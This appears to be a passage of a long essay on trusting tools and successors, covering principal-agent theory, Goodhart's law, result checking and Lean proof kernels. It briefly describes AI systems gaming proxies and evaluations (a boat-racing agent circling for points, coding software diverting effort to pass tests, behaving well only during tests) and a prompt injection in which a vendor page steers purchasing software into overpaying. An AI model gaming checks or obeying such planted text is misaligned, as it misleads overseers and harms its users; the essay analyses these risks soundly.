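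Both problems still involve approving a design without foreseeing everything it will produce. This need is slight for the adding machine and considerable for the planner and the prover. A defender of the view could reply that it claims only this much, and that tools are the easy end of a scale with successors at the other. That is reasonable, but a solution at one end may not work at the other. The agent in the shop can avoid the Löbian obstacle by using a prover with a weaker logic, which would be a poor plan for a long line of successors. A theory of value loading would not help the shopkeeper find the 29 February bug.

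The theorems also leave out most of what the shopkeeper needs to know about a tool. They show when an agent has no reason to change itself, but an agent with bad goals may have no such reason either. They also assume that the machine works. Demski and colleagues say that hardware details are unimportant as long as the hardware can be relied on to run the software faithfully, but the shopkeeper cannot assume this when she moves the program to a new computer.

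In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of his current research written for a training programme, Demski presents an agent's trust in itself as the simpler case, which he studies first to help clarify when humans can justifiably trust AI systems. He thinks there are still fundamental unknowns about how one agent can trust another, partly because intelligent agents can break previously reliable patterns, often deliberately. The billing program may fail in a situation its tests did not cover, but it will not behave well during the tests in order to behave differently afterwards.

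## Whether principal-agent theory applies to something without interests

Principal-agent theory studies delegates whose interests differ from the principal's and whom the principal cannot fully observe, such as a clerk who works hard during his trial month and slackens off afterwards. MIRI treats making tools and successors as a special case of the same problem. But a billing program that takes over the clerk's job has no interests, so it is not obvious how much of the theory still applies.

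### Agency costs

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, were mainly concerned with managers who run companies for shareholders. They define an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more persons engage another person to perform a service and give him some authority to make decisions. If both parties are "utility maximizers", the delegate will probably not always act in the principal's best interests. The resulting agency costs have three parts:

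- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and controlling the delegate. Jensen and Meckling include the cost of budget limits, pay policies and operating rules.
- Bonding costs are what the delegate spends to guarantee that he will not harm the principal, or that he will compensate her if he does.
- Residual loss is the value that the principal still loses because the delegate's decisions differ from those that would have been best for her.

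If the shopkeeper spends two hours a month checking the clerk's sums, her time is a monitoring cost. If the clerk leaves a week's wages with her as a deposit, doing without that money is a bonding cost. If he still sends his friends their bills late, the interest she loses is part of the residual loss.

### Hidden action

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, modelled one source of these costs, which is that the principal sees the result of the work but not what the delegate did to produce it. The work brings in an amount of money x, which depends on the delegate's action a (usually his effort) and on luck. The principal pays him a share s(x) and keeps the rest. Her problem is to choose a pay rule s and an action a that

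maximise E[G(x − s(x))]

subject to two constraints:

- Participation: E[U(s(x))] − V(a) ≥ H
- Incentive: a is the action that maximises E[U(s(x))] − V(a)

E is the average over luck, and G measures how much the principal values the money she keeps. U measures how much the delegate values his pay, V(a) measures how much he dislikes the effort, and H is the least he will accept. The participation constraint requires that the job be worth taking. The principal cannot see the delegate's effort, so the incentive constraint limits her to the effort he would choose for himself under her pay rule.

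If the principal could see the delegate's effort, she could ignore the incentive constraint and simply penalise him for doing too little. Economists call this the first-best outcome. If she can't see it, his pay has to depend on the result of his work, x, which is partly due to luck, and a delegate who dislikes risk then bears more of it than would be ideal.

Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. With one choice of numbers, an owner who can see his effort pays him a fixed 1/4, and the machine runs for an average of 1 unit of time. If she cannot see his effort, the best pay rule gives him more the longer the machine runs, but he makes half the effort and the machine runs half as long on average. A weighted total of the two parties' welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

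### The same problem with a program

When the shopkeeper uses her program, the participation constraint disappears because the program cannot refuse the job. She still pays for a computer and electricity, but she does not have to make the work attractive. The incentive constraint also disappears, because the program does not dislike effort.

Holmstrom deals with a similar case in a footnote. If the delegate does not mind working up to some limit he cannot exceed, he will work up to that limit and the principal gets the first-best outcome. By this reasoning, a tool should do as well as it can for its user, with no loss from hidden action. Since bills still go wrong, the losses must come from something outside the model. Holmstrom assumes that both parties agree on the probabilities and that the principal's payoff is an amount of money she can see. But the shopkeeper does not know how often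 her program makes mistakes, and she may not notice for months that a bill was wrong.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the economists' definition of adverse selection, in which the principal cannot fully assess a delegate's abilities before hiring him. A shopkeeper choosing between two billing programs likewise cannot fully assess their quality beforehand. The paper adds that even when principal and delegate have identical incentives, a gap in information can lead the delegate to do something the principal does not want.

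Monitoring costs also remain, but bonding costs largely disappear, since a program cannot leave a deposit. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, count constraints built into software as bonding. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly treats constraints and records of what the software did as counterparts to monitoring and bonding. But the user or the developer pays for these measures, so under Jensen and Meckling's definitions the user's share is closer to monitoring, which already includes operating rules.

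Residual loss does not require interests either. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a manufacturer whose purchasing software may reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The software follows it and buys at 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review, though it gains nothing by doing so. Darapaneni and colleagues trace such losses to three gaps: the principal cannot write down everything she wants, the software uses information she never sees, and she sees its results but not how it reached them. If software passes work along a chain and each step loses 3% of what the principal intended, five steps lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%.

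### Incomplete instructions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) concentrates on the first of these gaps. An ideal contract, which economists call a complete contingent contract, would state what the delegate receives for every action in every possible situation. In practice, nobody can write one. Even a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

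People leave such gaps for various reasons, most of which apply to the shopkeeper's program. She did not think of returned goods. She might know about a rare case and decide it is not worth an evening's programming. Some instructions, such as "send a reminder if it seems called for", are too vague for her to turn into code. She may also leave a rule out on purpose until she has seen a few months of bills. She can rewrite her program later without asking anyone, whereas she would have to renegotiate with a clerk, who might hold out for more money.

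Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare incomplete contracts with reward functions, which developers use to score an AI system's behavior during training. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle around targets that earned points and never finished the race.

Human delegates can often fill gaps in their instructions. Suppose a contract pays someone for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in the way. She will walk round it, although the contract does not mention vases. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult the laws and customs that supply the missing terms in human contracts. Their example also suggests that a lack of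 interests can make a delegate harder to manage in one way, because the interests that tempt a clerk to shirk also give him reasons to consider things his instructions left out.

Some advice about people still applies to software. Economists have argued for paying teachers a fixed salary because teachers paid by test scores may neglect skills that the tests do not measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the developers of a self-driving car may likewise need to reward speed less than they could, because it is much harder to reward making room for other drivers.

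### What checking achieves

Suppose guessing a total saves the clerk work worth $10 to him, but he loses $200 if the shopkeeper catches him. If she checks a share p of the bills at random, and a check always exposes a guess, guessing costs him $200p on average. He gains by guessing only if that is less than $10, which means p is below 5%. By checking slightly more than one bill in twenty, she deters him from guessing any of them. If a check costs her $0.20, she spends about a cent per bill. Once he stops guessing, the checks catch no guesses, but she has to keep making them.

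Now suppose her program gets one bill in 1,000 wrong, and each wrong bill costs her $500. Checking does not change how often the program makes mistakes. The average loss is $0.50 per bill, so a check that catches a share q of errors saves an average of $0.50q per bill. If each check costs $0.20, checking saves money only when q is more than 40%. A quick look over the printout that catches 30% of errors saves an average of $0.15, which is less than it costs, and checking half as many bills would only halve the loss.

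The clerk also must not know which bills she will check, or he could guess the others. With the program, she can always check the largest bills, where mistakes probably cost the most.

The 40% figure applies only if each error is separate. If finding one wrong bill leads her to a bug that would have spoiled nine more, the discovery saves $5,000 and the check needs to catch only 4% of errors. Checking a new program may therefore be worthwhile even when the same checks on an old one are not.

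Darapaneni and colleagues have a more general formula for deciding how much of a system's work to review. If u is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action and β the extent to which errors spread, the average cost per action is

c(1 − u) + hu(1 + βu).

When errors do not spread, β is 0 and the best policy is to review everything if h is greater than c, and nothing if h is smaller. Reviewing only some actions can be best only when errors spread. For instance, with β = 1.5 and h = 0.3c, the best policy leaves about 78% of actions unreviewed. According to the book, nobody has measured these quantities in a real system. The formula also assumes that a review removes all of the harm, but the shopkeeper's quick look catches only 30% of errors.

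### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable target that someone uses in place of what they want. The shopkeeper wants her deliveries to arrive promptly and undamaged, but her route planner might only look for the shortest round. Goodhart's law, that optimising for a measure tends to spoil it, originally concerned statistical regularities that people used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

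Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy usually equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the best score also selects for error. Suppose the planner compares estimated times for 100 rounds that would all really take 60 minutes. Its estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate will typically be between 47 and 48 minutes. Nearly every day, the shopkeeper will find that the chosen round takes longer than estimated.

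In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works in ordinary cases and fails in extreme ones. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Distance is a good guide to driving time on normal roads, but not in a lane too narrow for the van. If a planner compares ten rounds, it may not include any that use the lane, but if it compares a million, it probably will.

MIRI's text describes a partial remedy called quantilization, in which the system picks at random from the top fraction f of a set of options instead of taking the best one. If the average error across the whole set is at most c, the system will overestimate its choice by at most c/f on average. For example, if the average error is 1 minute and the system picks from the top tenth, it will overestimate by at most 10 minutes on average. But someone has to find a set of options with a known average error, and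 lowering f can make the results look better while increasing the risk.

Causal Goodhart happens when acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a developer who builds so many windmills in a windy place that they slow the wind. Similarly, a planner that sends every van in town down a quiet road will make it busy.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. According to a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat with some caution, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a clerk paid a fee per bill could split each customer's purchases over two bills.

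Three of the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe require only someone who selects or changes things according to a score, while the adversarial variant also requires a second agent. A planner with no goals can therefore produce a plan that defeats its user's purpose, even though nobody is working against her.

The damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the proxy is the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the effect is weak. If very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, a higher proxy score goes with a worse result among the top-scoring options. The paper suggests that this may apply to almost any algorithm that changes a complex environment,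 even one without machine learning.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also provides experimental evidence, measuring what happens when developers optimise language models against a proxy score. It describes its models as too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, with the caveat that its results may not extend to systems that can.

According to MIRI's text, adversarial behavior might arise even without outside interference, because a large and rich enough set of possible solutions is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies, and a powerful enough search may find one. The search would then have produced something much like an agent. This can't happen with a route planner, which searches only through lists of streets, but a company that searches through possible programs for one that scores well on its tests has less reason to rule it out.

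In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critic of the classification doubts that Goodhart's original law was about anything like the regressional kind, and finds the adversarial kind too broad to be very useful. If that is right, it would be misleading to say that three quarters of Goodhart's law needs no opponent, though the van would still be stuck in the lane whatever the mistake is called.

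Checks can become proxies for good work. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that if a supervisor only approves or rejects work, an AI system that adapts to those decisions learns what the supervisor accepts, which may differ from doing the task well. The billing program does not adapt, but the shopkeeper who writes it does. If she keeps adjusting the code until fifty old bills come out right, she may end up with a program that works for those bills and few others.

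### Makers and sellers

Jensen and Meckling point out that a sale generally carries a continuing contract between the firm and the buyer, because the buyer can often demand a remedy if the product does not perform. A shopkeeper who buys her billing software therefore does have a delegate with interests, the software company, and both of Holmstrom's constraints apply to it. She must pay enough to make the sale worthwhile for the company, and the company decides how much to spend on testing, which she cannot see.

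Some of the standard remedies for principal-agent problems apply to the seller of a tool. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Michael Spence's model of a job market, in which employers offer higher wages to people with more education. Able applicants then reveal their ability by getting more education, provided that education is sufficiently harder for the others. A program cannot reveal its quality in this way, but its seller can by offering to pay for every wrong bill. This offer costs a careless company more than a careful one, so the buyer can infer something about the software from it. The offer is also a form of bonding.

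A seller may also be one of the "shadow principals" that Stocker and Lehr warned about. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping assistant whose operator told it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The extra money is useful to the operator but not to the assistant.

It can be difficult to tell whether anyone's interests explain what an assistant does. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) defines "adversarial delegation" as a case in which an assistant recommends more expensive products to richer users, even though they never asked it to consider what they could afford. The definition refers only to inputs and outputs, so it doesn't assume that the assistant has intentions. The operator might have planned the difference, or the assistant might have learned it from its training data without anyone noticing. The user overpays either way, but a new contract with the operator would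 be a more direct remedy if the operator had planned it.

Jensen and Meckling would probably have approved of looking for the people behind the software. They objected to treating firms as persons with motives, and compared a firm to the wheat market, whose behaviour results from the conflicting aims of many individuals. But if a shopkeeper wrote the program herself, there is no seller to find, and only the problems of quality, monitoring and incomplete instructions remain.

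### Whether it is the right theory

The first objection to applying principal-agent theory to tools is that rewards and penalties work through self-interest, which AI systems arguably lack (Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*). Developers might be able to give them some, but Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's argument that a program that cared about its own resources would have the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt also thinks incentives often address the wrong problem. A chatbot that gives a customer false information about an unfamiliar situation lacks competence, which rewards will not supply.

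*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) sets two conditions for using the theory: unequal information and conflicting goals. It describes the theory as largely irrelevant to earlier systems of cooperating software, whose developers assumed that all the parts had the same objectives. The billing program would fail the second condition because it has no goals.

Darapaneni and colleagues take the opposite view and call delegation to software a principal-agent problem "without divergent interests". They keep the analysis of costs and drop incentive pay. This approach has some precedent in work on people. Kolt mentions that John Hendry wrote about honest incompetence in human delegates in 2002. Kolt uses the theory to identify problems with AI systems, such as unequal information, but doubts its usual solutions.

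Another way to keep the theory is to assume that the tool has interests. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI system that divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, and that values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score. This can describe coding software that uses its capacity to pass evaluations without delivering what the customer ordered. The model is little help with the billing program, which has no spare capacity to divert. It also requires the economist to decide what the system values. Economists have plenty of independent evidence that clerks like money and rest, but much less about what software values, if it values anything.

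A reader of the forum post *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* suggests that the principal-agent model may be useful for thinking about AI even if most existing results do not apply. Something similar seems true of tools. Jensen and Meckling's categories still help the shopkeeper list what her program costs her, though one of them is nearly empty. But Holmstrom's theorems are about how to pay someone, and she is not paying anyone unless she bought the program.

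The main risk in keeping the theory is that people may also apply its rules of thumb to tools. Checking one bill in twenty was about enough to keep the clerk honest. If the shopkeeper checks her program's bills at the same rate, and its errors are unrelated, 95% of its mistakes will reach customers.

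## Whether a tool's results can be checked more cheaply than produced

Checking one bill in twenty misses most of the program's errors, so a shopkeeper who wants no wrong bills has to check them all. If she adds up each one again by hand, the program saves her no work. For some other tasks, checking a result takes far less work than producing it. Cook (2024) gives the example of two 1000-digit prime numbers in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Someone who knows only their product has practically no chance of finding them, but anyone can multiply a proposed pair and compare the result in a split second.

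If a check takes little effort and catches every error that matters, the user does not need to trust the tool. It can be badly written or come from a dishonest company, because she throws away its wrong results. She still relies on it to produce some results that pass, and the check covers only the result, not what else the tool did.

### Freivalds's test

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a program has to multiply

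A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

The right answer is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. A faulty program returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], with one wrong entry.

To test C, the user picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two always agree, because A(Br) = (AB)r. Here there are four possible vectors:

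| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

Half of the vectors reveal the error, and at least half will do so for matrices of any size. Let D be the difference between AB and C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry d in column j. If the user changes only the jth entry of r from 0 to 1, one entry of Dr changes by d, so that entry cannot be zero both times. The vectors therefore form pairs in which at least one member reveals the error. This holds even if someone chose the wrong entries to evade the check, provided that the user draws her vectors after she has received C. With twenty independent vectors, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576).

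Multiplying two 1000 by 1000 matrices by the standard method takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. One trial of the test takes about three million, so twenty trials take 60 million, roughly a seventeenth of the work. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, but below 60 rows, twenty trials take more work than multiplying the matrices again.

Faster methods of multiplying narrow the gap. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps for matrices with n rows. In November OpenAI proved that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt and rechecked that result. A trial needs only about n² steps, so the test still takes fewer steps than multiplying when the matrices are large enough, which would mean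 about 13 million rows for twenty trials if both step counts were exact. In practice, such theoretical methods usually have overheads so large that the standard method is the fairer comparison.

### Program checking

Freivalds's test uses nothing from the program except its answer. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined a broader kind of test, which can also run the program on other inputs. Suppose a program P has given an answer for the input x, and the user will accept a 1 in 2^k chance of being misled. A program checker has to meet two conditions:

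- If P is right on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

If the program P is right on input x but wrong on other inputs, the checker may either accept the result or report a bug. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to take less time than solving the problem, not counting the time it spends running P. A checker that solved the problem again could contain the same mistake as P.

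One of their examples is a program that compares two networks, G and H, and reports whether they are the same apart from the names of their points. If it reports that they differ, the checker tosses a coin, takes G on heads or H on tails, shuffles the names, and runs the program on G and the shuffled network. A correct program will answer "same" on heads and "different" on tails. But if G and H are really the same, the shuffled network gives no clue to how the coin landed, so each answer has a one in two chance of matching the coin. Twenty tosses again bring the chance of missing the error below one in a million.

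### Certificates

A program can also return evidence along with its answer. Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer surveyed such programs, called "certifying algorithms", in 2011. A certifying algorithm supplies a certificate with every answer, which is extra output that a simple checker can use to confirm that the answer is right.

Suppose the shopkeeper has two vans and a list of pairs of goods that must not travel together: bread and soap, soap and cheese, cheese and paint, paint and fish. A program reports that two vans are enough, and its certificate is a loading plan that puts bread, cheese and fish in one van and soap and paint in the other. She goes down her list and sees that no forbidden pair shares a van.

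Then she learns that fish must not travel with bread either, and the program reports that no plan exists. To check this without a certificate, she would have to try all 16 ways of splitting five goods between two identical vans. The certificate is a ring: bread, soap, cheese, paint, fish, and back to bread. Every neighbouring pair in the ring is on her list, so the goods would have to alternate between the vans, which is impossible with an odd number. In graph theory, the loading plan is a two-colouring and the ring is an odd cycle, and every graph has one or the other but never both.

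In this case, finding the certificate takes a program about as long as checking it. The checker is still useful because it only has to read down a list, which leaves less room for bugs. For harder problems, checking can also be faster. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Strub, 2026) presents a way to certify that a list of a polyhedron's corners is complete. The checker was typically 1.5 to more than 5 times as fast as a leading program for finding the corners.

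Some answers may have no short proof. The shopkeeper's route planner can show that a round is under 40 miles by listing the streets and their lengths. To prove that no round is shorter, it would have to rule out every alternative, and most computer scientists doubt that a short proof of this always exists.

A counterexample is also a certificate, since it proves a general claim false. The Jacobian conjecture, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces back to 1884, concerned maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another. According to the conjecture, if a map's Jacobian determinant (which measures how it scales small volumes) is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample, crediting the AI model Claude Fable. It sends (x, y, z)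 to the point with coordinates

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can confirm with a pencil that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture sends both (1, 0, 2) and (0, 6, −142) to (2, 6, 0), so the map has no inverse. Confirming that its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere takes longer. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that the formula was easy to verify because it was so short. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked version of the counterexample, dated the same day.

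### Proof checkers

Most theorems have no such short evidence, so the certificate has to be a whole proof. A proof assistant is a program in which people or other programs write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, large and possibly faulty components help to build a proof, and a small component, the kernel, then checks it (Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*). The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a natural fit for AI. A user who has the kernel check each proof also avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, because she never needs a general guarantee about whatever found the proof.

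On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique provides, which computer scientists take to mean that no efficient method exists. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

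*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai 2026) reports that OpenAI disproved the conjecture in November. The conjecture said that the number of edges one must follow to get from any corner of a polytope (a flat-faced solid in any number of dimensions) to any other never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and faces. Kalai had led an online collaboration on the problem in 2010. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. Nobody could check the counterexample by hand, since the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI system that Huiberts consulted.

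Mathematicians have started to treat results without such a certificate more cautiously. On 5 December, Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, described two AI proofs that some four-dimensional spaces match the sphere topologically but not smoothly. Lean had checked only one. Morrison wrote "maybe it is nonsense!" about the other, even though it used methods that Morrison had helped to invent.

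Caution about unformalised results is justified. OpenAI itself warned that some of its own "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Three of those unformalised papers had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Formalisation can also improve human proofs. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) translated a paper by three mathematicians into Lean without AI, and found and repaired many errors and omissions.

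### What people must still read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one intended. The Xena Project gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all 0. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, although no proof of it would pass. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because a proof of it can pass.

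In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

Reading statements is usually much less work than reading proofs. For ten results that OpenAI released in the summer, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. But the definitions behind a statement can be much longer than the statement itself. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena author had not met anyone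 who claimed to have checked all the important ones, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. This is decent evidence, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it is odd to use the proof to check the specification.

Even careful owners of Lean files can misdescribe them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* re-examined 26 files that its site had described as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site overstated what the files proved.

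Software can do part of the comparison. Lean's reference manual describes Comparator, a tool that takes a statement the user has already checked and an untrusted proof from someone else. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. It builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because code that comes with a proof could do damage when it runs.

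The Xena author took the same precaution with Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking a whole proof of this kind can require a more powerful computer than an ordinary user has, even if each step is trivial to check.

Accepting a result also means accepting Lean's axioms. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus an assumption about infinitely many very large infinite sets is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove that the two systems also have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, which concerns whole numbers and sets of them. For statements of that kind, Lean's rules add no risk beyond that of the extended set theory.

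### Faults in the kernel

The kernel is also a program, and in 2026 people began to find faults in it using powerful AI models. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the fault did not affect people who used Comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. The kernel accepted the false proof. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain nested definitions. A separately written checker, nanoda, did check that part, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. On 28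 July Kiran Gopinathan reported a much shorter proof of a contradiction that used the kernel bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) concluded that independent checking was hardly worthwhile. He knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He prefers an older design in which the programming language allows only the rules of inference to create theorems, so nobody needs to store proofs for a second check. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a separate checker, had caught every one. That weakens Paulson's case, although people had gone looking for these mistakes. Lean's release notes also record a later bogus proof that both checkers accepted, so the two can fail together.

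A fault outside the kernel can still mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with the blue check marks that normally mean the kernel has accepted it. A bug in how Lean cuts up text strings caused this, and the developers have since patched it.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Lean began to include in October. Claude wrote it under Joachim Breitner's supervision. It comes with a proof that it will not accept a contradiction, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. It can recheck Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds.

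The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the kernel could in principle hide a bug in con-leche. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also cause it to accept a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language with a different compiler, so that a user can run both versions. A false proof is unlikely to pass both, but running both doesn't help if the theorem is stated wrongly.

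Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that people used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### Whether checking is easier in general

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, argues that checking is not, in general, easier than producing. He thinks people get the opposite impression from the problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe some of these are hard to solve. But a problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so we can learn little from these examples about other problems.

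Writing a program that eventually stops takes a few seconds, but checking whether someone else's program will stop is much harder. Alan Turing proved that no method can do it for every program. For example, a program could search through all the proofs in arithmetic and stop if it finds a contradiction. Anyone who could tell whether it stops would know whether arithmetic is consistent.

The shopkeeper can fairly reply that she does not need a method that works for every program. She can reject any program she is unsure about and ask for another, or accept only programs that come with a proof that they stop. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato support her to some extent in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, where they prove a precise version of the common belief that finding true claims about a program is harder than checking claims that someone else supplies. *On the Query Complexity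 of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* adds that checking can also make production easier, because a language model can manage some otherwise intractable tasks if a checker can tell whether an unfinished text could still be completed to meet the requirements.

Rejecting doubtful cases works less well if the results were selected for passing the check. A search that tries a million candidates until one satisfies the shopkeeper will tend to find the gaps in her check, as Goodhart's law predicts. Freivalds's test, unlike a glance over a printout, still works on such results because every wrong matrix, however it was found, fails with at least half of the possible vectors.

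A result is also hard to check when the person checking it cannot state what she wants. Suppose she pays a contractor for an online shop and receives thousands of lines of code. She wants the shop to work as she imagined and to have no security holes. Formal tools can compare the code with a specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code, and she may not know what she wants until she has used the shop for a while. Choosing a refrigerator is a smaller example of the same problem. She has no formula for a good one and may notice only after a month that the noise annoys her.

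Someone who could never build a refrigerator can still tell whether it keeps milk cold. This supports the view that checking is usually easier than producing, and it explains why buying a refrigerator makes sense. But she can't tell from the cold milk whether the wiring will start a fire in five years. Whether she can do without trust depends on which properties matter for the task and whether each has a practical test, and an easy test of one property does not make up for a missing test of another.

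## Whether a tool can be shown reliable before it is used

Checking a result helps only if there is time to act on what the check finds. The software that flies an aircraft may issue new commands ten times a second, and finding a wrong one afterwards doesn't help the passengers. The shopkeeper has a milder version of this problem if her program emails each bill as soon as it calculates it. She then needs evidence about the program itself before it runs.

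### Testing

Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that in one sense it has no reliability to measure, because a program either meets its specification or does not. Whether a flawed program fails on a given run depends on the input, which can vary by chance. If it mishandles one kind of bill, it fails as often as that kind of bill turns up.

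Let p be the probability that the program gets a bill wrong, and suppose it is the same for every bill. The chance that n bills in a row come out right is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

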